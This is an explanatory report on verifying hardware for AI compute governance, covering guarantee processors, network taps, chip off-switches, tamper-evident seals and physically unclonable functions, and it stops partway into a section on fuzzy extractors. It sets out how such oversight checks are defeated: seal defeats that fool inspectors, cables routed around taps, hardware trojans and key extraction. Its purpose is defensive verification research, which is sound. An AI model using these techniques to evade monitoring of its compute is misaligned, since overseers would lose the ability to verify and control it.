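# Verifying AI safety hardware: tamper-evident packaging, physically unclonable functions and diversity across vendors

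## What is AI safety hardware, and what has to be verified about it?

AI safety hardware is physical equipment that monitors, limits or proves what an AI system does, or what the computer chips running it do. A power meter on a rack of AI chips and a button that halts a robot arm can both serve as safety hardware. In this report, a "safety device" is any such piece of equipment, and its "operator" is whoever installs and relies on it.

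Most recent work on safety devices concerns the data centres where companies train and run large AI models. Chips attract regulators because they are physical. Unlike data and algorithms, they cannot be copied and sent round the world, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Proposals for inspecting data centres usually involve a prover, who runs the AI hardware and makes statements about its use, and a verifier, perhaps a regulator or a rival state, who wants evidence that the statements are true.

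Safety devices are supposed to supply that evidence, and some studies assume that the devices can be trusted. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for example, examines how much hidden computing an inspector could rule out by monitoring a data centre's electricity use, and it assumes a meter whose readings nobody can forge. That simplification is fair for the study's question, but in a real data centre somebody would have to make the meter's readings unforgeable in a building that the prover controls.

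### Four safety devices

A guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between an AI chip and everything the chip connects to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that can read the data and instructions going in and out, and that encrypts and signs what leaves. A developer could then prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without showing anyone the model. One enclosure would hold both the guarantee processor and the AI chip. If someone broke in, separate circuitry would wipe the private key that signs the claims, and could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip. The design is still a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

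A network tap reads the traffic on a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design one for the link between a data centre and the outside world in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The tap overwrites the packet fields in which a prover could hide messages, then computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Only the hashes go to the verifier, who can later demand the original data for checking at a separate, confidential facility. The building blocks are already used in financial regulation and military networks, but no one has yet demonstrated the whole device in hardware.

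A licensing module shuts a chip down unless the chip has current permission to run. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip. A block generates a random number, the chip's owner passes it to an authority, and the authority returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number. A valid licence adds to an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the block halts the essential circuit it controls. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly half a per cent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The default is "off" because a stop signal can't reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place.

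Nobody has yet put that design on an AI chip, but simpler licensing is commercially available. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock functions of an Intel chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms, classes both guarantee-processor claims and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

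The emergency stop on an industrial robot is safety hardware already in ordinary use. It limits what the machine does, whatever the machine's software commands. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, advise against relying solely on commands from the main application to stop a machine, so that the stop still works after an attacker has taken over the main controller. They also warn that wireless and software links in a stop circuit are open to attack. The operator therefore has to protect everything from the button to the brake.

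The checks now running at scale on AI chips are more modest. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying which chips they hold and where. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act, a bill still before the US Congress in November 2026, would likewise locate chips without disabling them. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill for next year that would require every advanced processor to check its own licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

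### Identity, integrity and soundness

To rely on any of these devices, an operator needs three separate claims to hold. Identity means the device is the unit it is said to be. Integrity means nobody has altered it since some known time. Soundness means it had no hidden function at that time.

Suppose a network tap arrives at a data centre with its seals intact. It proves possession of a secret key that matches the maker's records, and nobody has touched it since it left the factory. But the firm that supplied its hashing circuit added a few gates that, when a certain pattern appears in a packet, leave the next stretch of traffic out of the hash. The tap's identity and integrity are both intact, yet it is worthless to the verifier. Examining the seals or the key would not reveal the extra gates, because both are exactly as the maker left them.

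A technician could also rewrite the tap's firmware through a maintenance port and leave its key in place. The tap would then still prove its identity, even though it had lost its integrity. Feng and colleagues, writing about robots, point out that authenticating a device does not establish its integrity, and that a hardware root of trust (the fixed code and keys from which a device's start-up checks begin) does not show that the chip is free of malicious changes.

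Whether tampering is a failure of integrity or of soundness depends on whether it happened after or before a cutoff, which the operator has some choice in setting. The cutoff is usually enrolment, when a device's responses or keys are first recorded as the baseline for all later checks. If the tap is enrolled at the factory, tampering in transit is an integrity failure, and a later comparison may expose it. If the tap is enrolled only on delivery, that tampering becomes part of the baseline, and only a search for hidden functions, which is much harder, could find it.

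Soundness also depends on whose interests are at stake. The verifier worries that a network tap will miss traffic, while the prover worries that the verifier's tap contains something extra. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that, without strong precautions, network taps and sensors could carry hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

### Attacks from design to disposal

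The tap can be compromised at the design stage. Chip designers license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms, and an adversary can plant malicious logic in one of these blocks. A malicious design is hard to detect because every unit contains it, and a chip that matches the design exactly is still malicious. Petrie notes a related weakness in random number generators, whose integrity is difficult to verify.

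During fabrication, an attacker with access to the factory can alter the masks, the stencils that print the circuit onto silicon. This creates a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. The trojan can stay inactive through ordinary testing until a rare trigger activates it, and nobody can patch it after the chip has shipped. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

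Assemblers put the chip in a package, mount the package on a board and load firmware onto the board, and counterfeit or tampered components can enter at each step. A dealer may sell counterfeit parts, or someone may swap the silicon inside a genuine-looking package. Even a counterfeiter who only wants money leaves the operator with a device whose behaviour is unknown. Firmware from a board supplier can also contain a backdoor.

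The tap is then shipped, which exposes it to interdiction, the interception of a device in transit in order to alter or replace it. The smuggling of AI chips suggests that shipments are loosely monitored. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes shell companies in third countries that import processors legally, relabel them and send them on to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time. Those smugglers want the chips intact, but if a shipment can be relabelled and diverted unnoticed, someone could also tamper with the devices in it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests video surveillance in transit as well as at data centres and storage sites.

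At installation, the danger is that the operator checks one tap but a lookalike goes into the rack. A simpler attack is to leave the genuine tap in place and run a second cable around it. None of the three claims covers this bypass, because they all concern the device and not its position. Cankaya and colleagues' design therefore requires physical monitoring of the whole facility.

Repairs give insiders, people with authorised access, a legitimate reason to open the case. Many circuit boards keep debug ports for diagnosis, and Feng and colleagues describe how a visitor can use an unlocked port to halt the processor, read its memory or plant code. If a repair breaks a seal, the operator can no longer vouch for the device, which needs to be examined and enrolled again before it returns to use.

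A scrapped tap is still a security risk if it contains its key. A buyer can take their time extracting the key, since no inspector will check the device, and then load the key into a counterfeit tap. O'Gara and colleagues identify this danger in schemes that locate chips by timing their signed replies, where an owner who can extract a chip's private key can have a different chip elsewhere answer in its place. Baker and colleagues want to track samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, and the devices that monitor those chips need to be tracked at least as carefully.

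### Who the attacker is

In security writing, an adversary is anyone who tries to get around a mechanism. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that the adversary may simply be a company evading a regulation. Chip security has mostly meant protecting users from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues observe that with safety devices the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the hardware.

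Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers by what they can realistically do.

- **Commercial actors** want to escape licence fees or reporting duties. They mostly attack logic: weakly protected firmware, flaws in the licence check, or workloads rearranged to look like something else. Signed firmware and a properly enforced secure boot, which refuses to start unsigned code, can in principle deal with them.
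- **Well-resourced non-state groups** can add physical attacks on selected units. With equipment on open sale they can infer keys from a chip's power use or radio emissions, or upset a licence check with a brief voltage glitch. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave Petrie enough room for defences against this.
- **States** can strip a chip, probe it and rewire it with a focused ion beam. Such work goes chip by chip and does not scale to thousands, so Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat: one backdoor, inserted during design, fabrication or packaging, reaches a whole production run.

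The argument about scale is sound for AI chips but weaker for the devices that guard them. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips may send its outside traffic through far fewer taps, so a state that would never edit all the chips by hand could well have the resources to edit every tap.

A description of an attacker should cover both their resources and how much they want to avoid discovery. The CNAS report distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid getting caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

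A covert adversary cheats only if the chance of being caught is low enough. Let *G* be the gain from undetected cheating, *L* the loss if caught, and *p* the probability of detection. Cheating is worthwhile on average when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive. As *L* approaches zero, the required probability approaches 1, and if the attacker also keeps the gain after being caught, no value of *p* will deter it.

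*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes tamper evidence, which makes physical manipulation detectable afterwards, from tamper responsiveness, in which manipulation triggers an automatic reaction such as deleting stored secrets. CNAS judges that tamper-evident chips could suffice where occasional physical inspections are possible, and Ansari recommends the same standard against states, on the model of international nuclear inspections. Both positions assume that the state wants to avoid being caught, since tamper evidence deters only attackers who fear detection. In Petrie's most demanding case, a state possesses the chips and attacks them openly, so a broken seal would reveal nothing new. Protecting against that attacker requires tamper responsiveness, with the device shutting down, or at least losing its keys, before the attacker can use it.

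The main defences divide among the three claims as follows.

| Defence | What it is | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Seal or tamper-evident packaging | A closure that shows lasting traces if someone opens it | Integrity |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | A housing that senses intrusion and reacts, for example by erasing keys | Integrity |
| Physically unclonable function (PUF) | A structure whose random manufacturing variation gives each copy a distinct, hard-to-copy response | Identity |
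| Manufacturer's certificate | A signed statement from the maker that a particular key belongs to a genuine device | Identity |
| Attestation | A signed statement by the device about its identity and the code it is running | Identity, and integrity of the software |
| Chip inspection | Imaging or dismantling of sample chips to compare them with the design | Soundness, as far as the design itself is honest |
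| Devices from several vendors | Separate devices doing the same job, so that one bad unit cannot settle the result | Soundness, by limiting the harm from a hidden function |
| Custody records and spot checks | A log of who held each device, with inspections of a random sample | Identity and integrity |

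## What can seals and tamper-evident packaging show?

*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) distinguishes seals, which only record that access happened, from locks, which are meant to prevent it. Tearing a seal off does not defeat it, because the next inspector will see the damage. To defeat a seal, an intruder has to get in without leaving any trace that the usual inspection would find, so a seal's effectiveness depends on the quality of that inspection.

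### How a passive seal works

Passive seals need no power. They rely on a random physical feature that is hard to copy, and on a record of that feature that the attacker cannot change. A manufacturer could use one, for example, when sending a network tap to a data centre.

1. The manufacturer closes the case and puts a seal over the join. The seal contains a random feature, such as the scatter of reflective flakes in a clear coating.
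2. The manufacturer photographs the flakes and sends the picture to the operator separately from the tap. If the picture travelled in the same box, an attacker who replaced the seal could replace the picture too.
3. When the tap arrives, the operator photographs the seal, compares the two images and checks the rest of the case for damage.
4. If the images differ, the operator treats the tap as compromised. If they match, the seal is probably the original, and nobody has visibly disturbed it since the first photograph.

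The random feature is meant to prevent substitution. An attacker can break a plain seal and fit a new one of the same make, and a serial number is little help if the attacker can print it. For this reason, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, puts more elaborate identifiers in its seals, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. American and European laboratories have tested similar seals for use in dismantling warheads. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) explains that many of these seals depend on physical randomness so that nobody can reproduce a broken one.

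A matching seal allows an earlier finding to be relied on later. IAEA inspectors count the material in a container once, seal it, and can rely on the same count at their next visit if the seal is intact. Similarly, if the seal on the tap is intact on arrival, whatever the manufacturer knew about the tap at the factory can still be applied to it, but the seal itself is not evidence that the tap was sound when it was sealed.

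A seal also protects only the join it covers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a training overview from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, treats the container as no less important than the seal and warns that it still gets too little attention. Someone who cuts through the back of a case and repairs the hole does not need to touch the seal on the front. A network tap's cooling vents, cable openings and maintenance port also offer ways past the seal.

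### Labels, loops, fibres and flakes

Adhesive labels, the simplest seals, break up when someone peels them away, and the pieces will not stick back down cleanly. Labels are cheap and quick to apply, but Sandia National Laboratories list them for jobs of 24 hours or less. Security bags use the same principle with more safeguards. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) describes a bag whose closing tape has several layers of glue that tear apart on removal. The bag's number is in the adhesive, and small print along the edges exposes any cut that someone has rejoined. But the same study presents five ways to conceal that someone has opened the bag.

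A loop seal is a wire that passes through a hasp or around an object, with both ends locked into a small body. It shows if someone has cut the wire or opened the body. The IAEA's traditional version is a metal cap about the size of a coin, with random scratches on its inner surfaces. Staff record the scratches before an inspector takes the seal into the field, and check them again after the inspector cuts it off and brings it back.

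In a fibre-optic seal, the loop is a bundle of thin glass or plastic fibres. When an inspector closes the body of a COBRA seal, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone through the loop then produces a pattern of bright and dark points, which the inspector photographs. The inspector can check the seal without removing it. COBRA seals cost more than ordinary loops and take longer to fit. In 2016 the IAEA was using about 2,000 of them a year, typically alongside metal seals so that an intruder would have to defeat both.

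Reflective-particle tags consist of flakes of hematite, an iron mineral, in clear acrylic. The flakes settle at random and sparkle differently from each angle, which makes the pattern extremely difficult to duplicate. The tag is also awkward to read, because the camera has to return to almost the same position each time. Glitter in clear nail varnish is a home-made equivalent. These coatings suit computer equipment because they can be applied over a screw or a seam, whereas a loop seal needs something to pass through.

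Packaging can also have a random pattern. Sandia National Laboratories describe a shrink-wrap made of several printed films that overlap unpredictably as they tighten round an object. It fits odd shapes and needs few tools, but it is not very durable. An operator might wrap a tap in it for transit and use a coating to protect the tap during its years in a rack.

### How easily seals fail

Roger Johnston led teams that tested seals at the US national laboratories Los Alamos and, later, Argonne. In the 1996 study, he and Garcia examined 94 designs, from adhesive tape to electronic seals, most of them in widespread use. They defeated all 94, demonstrating 132 defeats in total with tools and supplies that anyone can buy and one person can carry. The average defeat took 4.3 minutes and cost $56, with times ranging from three seconds to about two hours. In most cases the team opened the seal, closed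 it again and repaired the damage, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, extended the work, and by 2010 the collection had grown to 244 designs. More than half of these were in use for critical purposes, and 19 per cent had some role in nuclear safeguards. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, give these results for one person using simple methods:

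| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating it on another seal | 62 cents | 9 cents |

More expensive or sophisticated seals were not much harder to defeat. In the 1996 study, an extra dollar in a seal's price added less than a second to the time an attacker needed. The 2010 results show only a weak link between a seal's technical sophistication and its resistance to attack.

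The 1996 times are for a well-practised attacker and exclude the time spent practising. The team judged each defeat against the inspection that the seal's users normally carried out, so careless inspection made a seal easier to defeat. Johnston and Garcia believed that small, cheap changes to most of the seals, or to how people used them, would make attacks much harder. The results are therefore better evidence about seals in ordinary use than about the best that a determined operator could achieve.

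Seals and tamper-evident packaging fail in large part because inspectors miss the signs of tampering. At a 2006 symposium, Johnston's team asked 71 tamper-detection specialists to examine packages that a college student had opened and reclosed using simple methods. The specialists did no better than chance. Johnston and Warner conclude that defeating a seal is mostly a matter of fooling people. For instance, a counterfeit seal only needs to resemble the original in the features an inspector will check.

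Their main recommendation concerns the "use protocol", which covers everything that happens to a seal from manufacture to disposal. An operator should control who can buy and store the seals, protect the reference records, and destroy used seals so that nobody can harvest their parts. Inspectors should handle examples of defeated seals and learn which attacks to expect. Johnston (2006) adds in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that any seal can be defeated, and that manufacturers and users tend to greatly overestimate how hard their own seals are to beat.

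Johnston and Warner also propose replacing ordinary seals with "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal stores evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. An anti-evidence seal holds a secret that it erases when opened, so the intruder would have to restore information they never had. Many of these designs need batteries and sensors, and the developers list false alarms and handling secret keys among the unsolved problems. Enclosures that erase their own keys, covered in a later section, use the same idea.

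### The seals nuclear inspectors use now

The IAEA verified 26,000 seals in 2023, more than any AI treaty is likely to need in its early years. The agency is now replacing its metal cap seal, which dates from the 1960s, with the field verifiable passive seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, the inspector fits the new seal without tools and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters in Vienna. On a later visit, the inspector photographs the seal again with a dedicated reader and compares the images on the spot.

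Speed and cost were the main reasons for the change. An inspector had to cut off each metal seal and take it to Vienna, so evidence of tampering might emerge only after the inspector had left the country. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, say that checking seals in the field gives timelier results and may save money. White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, add a security reason, which is that an adversary can exploit any weakness in a design for as long as it stays in service. They also advise replacing individual seals from time to time so that nobody has years to plan an attack on one.

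The replacement was still under way in August 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A new electronic seal had also begun to replace the older electronic model and was in use at eight facilities in four countries. For some spent-fuel casks, inspectors use the surface of the weld that closes the cask as its identifier instead of attaching a separate seal. They scan the weld with a laser and compare the result with an earlier scan.

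White and colleagues' prototype, the Puck, shows how hard it is to make a seal that is both sensitive and durable. It is a clear plastic disc full of coloured beads that turn black on contact with air. An inspector can see the change without a reading device, and the beads are arranged differently in every disc. Of 83 discs, one changed colour when it should not have, and four more did so when the team inserted the wire. The discs that passed darkened with age. After three or four months at room temperature, some looked tampered with, and at 55 °C the darkening was visible within days. Such a seal would be a poor choice for the hot side of a server rack, because inspectors would soon learn to ignore black discs.

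Even a perfect seal is useless if inspectors cannot check it. In 2026, more than a year after the first strikes, IAEA inspectors still could not return to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, and the agency could not confirm that all the declared material was still in peaceful use, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). An agreement that relies on seals in data centres must also guarantee inspectors access to them.

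### Routers and AI servers in transit

The best-documented case of interdiction comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Its internal newsletter article *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) describes how staff intercepted servers and routers being shipped to surveillance targets. They took the devices to a secret location, installed implants that would later connect to the agency, then repackaged the devices and sent them on. One implant connected after several months. The article became public in 2014 with a photograph of staff opening a box. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identifies the box as a Cisco router's.

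Ordinary packaging would have shown the customer very little, because the staff opened it carefully and closed it again. A coating with a random pattern over the router's screws would have been a better defence if Cisco had photographed it at the factory and sent the picture separately, because the agency would then have had to copy the pattern or find a way round it. But the agency had a workshop, trained staff and control of the parcel, and Johnston's team usually needed less than a minute to defeat a seal. A broken seal would have been very strong evidence that somebody had opened the router, but an intact one would have been only modest evidence that nobody had.

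Schneier reports in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that Cisco sent equipment to false addresses. This makes it harder for an agency to identify a parcel going to its target, but it does not reveal tampering with a parcel the agency has already found.

In the second case, which involves AI hardware, US authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of servers to find out whether smugglers were diverting them to China, according to the Reuters reporting in The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones in the packaging and some inside the servers. Reuters' sources did not know who had installed them or where on the route. Nvidia denied putting secret trackers in its products, and Dell said it did not know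 of any such government programme.

Whether a seal would have revealed a tracker depends on where and when someone installed it. A tracker stuck to the outside of a box does not disturb any seal. If someone added one inside a server after Dell had sealed the case, the seal should have shown it, but if the tracker went in earlier, the seal would have been intact and the buyer would have had no warning. Reuters' sources could not narrow down when the trackers were installed, but checking seals at each handover could have done so.

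However, the buyer could not have learned from a broken seal who had opened the server. One source had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers, so the police, a reseller or a foreign intelligence service could have opened it. An operator who buys a safety device through such a chain has to reject a unit with a broken seal, even if the most likely explanation is harmless.

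### Do weak seals still protect a large data centre?

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring to the enclosures around AI chips. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but argue that defeating the seals on a large fraction of the chips in a data centre without detection would probably still be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a check for modified chips as easy if the chips have good tamper evidence to begin with.

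A state or a large company could easily afford to defeat thousands of seals, so price isn't what makes the attack difficult. At Johnston and Warner's average figures, repeating a defeat on 10,000 seals would cost about $6,200 and take 233 hours, or about a week for six people. Altering the hardware behind each seal would take much longer.

The risk of a mistake might deter the attacker. Suppose inspectors examine every enclosure, and each defeated seal has an independent 1 per cent chance of being noticed. An attacker who opens one enclosure then has a 99 per cent chance of success, but one who opens 1,000 is almost certain to be caught. Cameras and the need for more people to keep quiet also make a large operation riskier. So Petrie and Aarne's argument is plausible where cheating requires thousands of altered chips, as it would for a large hidden training run, and where the attacker fears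 exposure.

Inspecting many seals helps less if the chances of detecting tampering on each one are not independent. If all the seals in a data centre have the same design, an attack that the inspection can't detect on one will probably go undetected on the others. The specialists at the 2006 symposium would not have done better by examining a thousand more packages. An attacker can also defeat every seal at once by bribing an inspector or altering the reference photographs.

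Petrie and Aarne point out that sealing a whole rack is quicker than sealing each chip, but lets an intruder reach several chips with one break-in. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips in sealed racks of 72 would have about 1,400 enclosures.

The argument fails when a single device is critical, as a network tap can be, because an attacker could spend months preparing to open it. One compromised chip enclosure can also matter more than its share of the computing power suggests. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for encrypting traffic between chips, each guarantee processor shares a key with every chip that receives its data. An attacker who breaks into one recipient could read or forge messages from every sender whose key that recipient holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders periodically use an unshared key to sign a summary of what they have sent, which would limit forgery but not eavesdropping.

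Having few critical devices helps the operator by making it affordable to watch each one closely. A tap could have its own camera, two different kinds of seal and a weekly inspection. But if an inspector finds a broken seal that was intact a week earlier, the verifier has to discard everything the tap has reported since then and can't recover any traffic the tap may have missed.

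## How does a physically unclonable function identify a device?

An intact seal does not identify the chip inside the case. A chip can identify itself by proving that it holds a secret key, but an attacker may be able to extract a key from permanent memory. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key permanently by deriving it from accidental differences between chips. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) points out that nobody, including the original manufacturer, can reproduce those differences on purpose.

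A PUF takes an input, called a challenge, and returns an output, called a response, which is nearly the same each time the chip receives that challenge. The idea began in optics with *Physical One-Way Functions* (2002), in which Pappu and colleagues shone a laser through a transparent token and used the resulting speckle pattern as the token's fingerprint.

### Where the randomness comes from

Most processors contain static random-access memory (SRAM), which loses its contents when the power goes off. Each SRAM cell consists of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, with the output of each feeding the input of the other. The pair can rest in either of two states. When the power comes on, slight mismatches between the transistors tip the cell towards one state. A badly mismatched cell starts in the same state almost every time, whereas a well-balanced cell may start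 in either. Reading a block of memory before any program writes to it therefore gives a mostly repeatable pattern particular to that chip, with the block's address as the challenge and the start-up values as the response.

A ring-oscillator PUF instead uses differences in speed between ring circuits. Each ring is an odd number of inverters connected in a loop, so its signal never settles and flips back and forth at a rate that depends on the delay in each inverter. Paul, Dasgupta and Bhunia describe in *FDPUF* how a circuit compares two rings and outputs a 0 or a 1 depending on which is faster. The rings have the same design, so manufacturing variation decides the result.

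In an arbiter PUF, two copies of a signal race along paths designed to be equally long. The paths run through a chain of stages, and each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight through one stage or swap tracks. At the end, a circuit called an arbiter records which signal arrived first. A new challenge sends the signals through a new combination of segments, so a different set of tiny delays determines which one wins. The chain typically has 64 to 512 stages, according to *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026).

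Chip factories try to minimise this kind of variation. Lippmann, Hatsch and colleagues (2023) explain in *VE-FIDES* that PUF designers therefore have to amplify what is left while keeping the output stable. They consider a perfectly stable circuit unrealistic at an acceptable cost. Temperature, supply voltage and ageing all flip some bits, so every practical scheme has to tolerate errors.

### Weak and strong PUFs

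Engineers call a PUF "weak" or "strong" according to how many challenges it accepts. An SRAM PUF is weak because it has only as many challenges as the memory has addresses. *DUFT* (Imam, Zafar and Munir, 2026) puts that number between 2<sup>10</sup> and 2<sup>30</sup>. An attacker with access to the memory could read every response. An arbiter PUF with 64 stages is strong because it has 2<sup>64</sup> challenges (about 18 billion billion), too many for anyone to record all the responses.

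Designers normally use a weak PUF to produce one secret key, which the chip regenerates whenever it starts up. A strong PUF suits repeated checks, because the operator can send a fresh challenge each time. The names don't rank the two types by security, since an attacker who collects enough responses from a strong PUF may be able to predict the rest.

### Checking a device after shipping

An operator can use a strong PUF as follows to confirm that the network tap delivered to a data centre is the one that left the factory.

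1. **Enrolment.** At the factory, the operator or a trusted agent sends the tap a large number of random challenges and records the responses. Reading each response several times exposes the unstable bits. In an SRAM scheme that *Statistical Analysis and Optimization of the MFA Protecting Private Keys* (2026) describes, 20 readings were enough to keep errors at a level the system could correct.
2. **Storage.** The operator files the challenge-response pairs in a secret database under the tap's serial number.
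3. **Shipping.** The tap travels to the data centre. The database does not travel with it.
4. **Challenge.** The tap reports its serial number. The operator looks up the record, picks a challenge that nobody has used since enrolment, and sends it.
5. **Comparison.** The tap returns its response. The operator counts the bits that differ from the stored one and accepts the tap if the count is no higher than a fixed threshold.
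6. **Disposal.** The operator deletes the pair, whatever the result. Anyone listening on the line now has both the challenge and the response, and could replay the response if the same challenge came up again.

A weekly check for five years would use 260 challenge-response pairs, which take little storage. But the database is sensitive, because a thief with a copy could program a counterfeit tap to give all the right responses.

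Some schemes do not use the table. In *A lightweight PUF-based authentication protocol* (2024), the server keeps a software model of the device's arbiter PUF, trained during enrolment, and calculates expected responses as needed. This saves space, but a thief who copied the model could impersonate the device indefinitely. *SPOQchain* (2024), a design for tracing goods through supply chains, describes a safer alternative based on zero-knowledge proofs. The device publishes a commitment, which is a value that fixes its secret response without revealing it. It later proves that it can still produce the response, which never leaves the device.

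### How often does the comparison go wrong?

The comparison can produce a false rejection, when too many of the genuine tap's response bits have flipped, or a false acceptance, when a different tap's response happens to be close enough to pass.

For example, a tap might give a 256-bit response. If two readings of the same tap differ in 6 per cent of bits on average, and readings of two different taps differ in 50 per cent, a reading of the genuine tap should differ from its enrolled response in about 15 bits (256 × 0.06), and a reading of any other tap in about 128. The operator could then accept a tap if 64 or fewer bits differ.

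If every bit varies independently of the others, the number of differing bits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Writing C(256, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 256, the error rates are:

- false acceptance = Σ C(256, *k*) × 0.5<sup>256</sup>, summed over *k* from 0 to 64, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>−16</sup>
- false rejection = Σ C(256, *k*) × 0.06<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.94<sup>256−*k*</sup>, summed over *k* from 65 to 256, or about 2 × 10<sup>−23</sup>

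An unrelated tap would pass about once in four quadrillion attempts, and the genuine tap would practically never fail. Both estimates depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which real chips do not quite satisfy.

Imam and colleagues measured 32 SRAM chips of one commercial type and found that two chips differed on average in 41 per cent of their stable bits, below the ideal of 50 per cent. They attribute this to a poor sample whose chips share some of their variation, since earlier studies of similar parts came closer to the ideal. An operator who buys a batch of taps from one production run could easily have a similar sample. Neighbouring cells on a chip may also resemble each other. The table shows how far these departures from the ideal could raise the false-acceptance rate in the example.

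| Assumption about other taps | Chance that another tap passes |
|---|---|
| Bits independent, 50 per cent differ | 1 in 4 million billion |
| Bits independent, 41 per cent differ | 1 in 17 million |
| 50 per cent differ, but cells always agree in groups of four | 1 in 26,000 |

Even a false-match rate of one in 17 million is low enough for checking a tap against the record for its own serial number. It is less adequate if the operator searches the records of 100,000 devices for a match, because the chance of at least one false match is then about 0.6 per cent.

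Errors within a chip also cluster. If they were independent, the variance of the error count would be slightly below its mean. Imam and colleagues found that the variance was about twice the mean on the SRAM chips and about five times the mean on a microcontroller with built-in SRAM. If the variance in the example were five times the mean, the acceptance limit would be fewer than six standard deviations above the expected 15 errors, compared with about 13 under independence. False rejections would still be rare, but their probability would be far higher than 2 × 10<sup>−23</sup>.

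The threshold of 64 is lenient for a PUF with so little noise. *Secure Authentication in Wireless IoT* (Lehn, Ahr and Schotten, 2026) recommends setting the threshold as low as the false-rejection target allows, since a device that fails by accident can try again with a new challenge. Lowering the threshold to 40 in the example would raise the false-rejection rate to about one in 90 million if errors are independent, but the false-acceptance rate for taps that differ in 41 per cent of bits would fall from one in 17 million to less than one in 10<sup>17</sup>.

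Lengthening the response widens the range of workable thresholds more than reducing its noise does. Lehn and colleagues tested six microcontrollers in a climate chamber at 21 °C, reading 2,048 bits at a time, and looked for acceptance thresholds that kept false rejections below 1 per cent and false acceptances below one in a million. Lengthening the response from 64 to 2,048 bits widened the range of such thresholds by about 28 percentage points. At 256 bits, taking a majority vote over 20 readings widened it by only about 6 points, as did the strongest error correction they tried. They measured the false rejections but calculated the false acceptances from the binomial model, so their experiment does not test whether different chips' responses are independent.

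### Turning a noisy response into a key

A threshold doesn't work when the response must serve as a cryptographic key, because a single wrong bit produces a different key. A fuzzy extractor solves this by generating a key and "helper data" at enrolment, then using the helper data to recover the same key from a later, noisy reading. The device can store the helper data openly.

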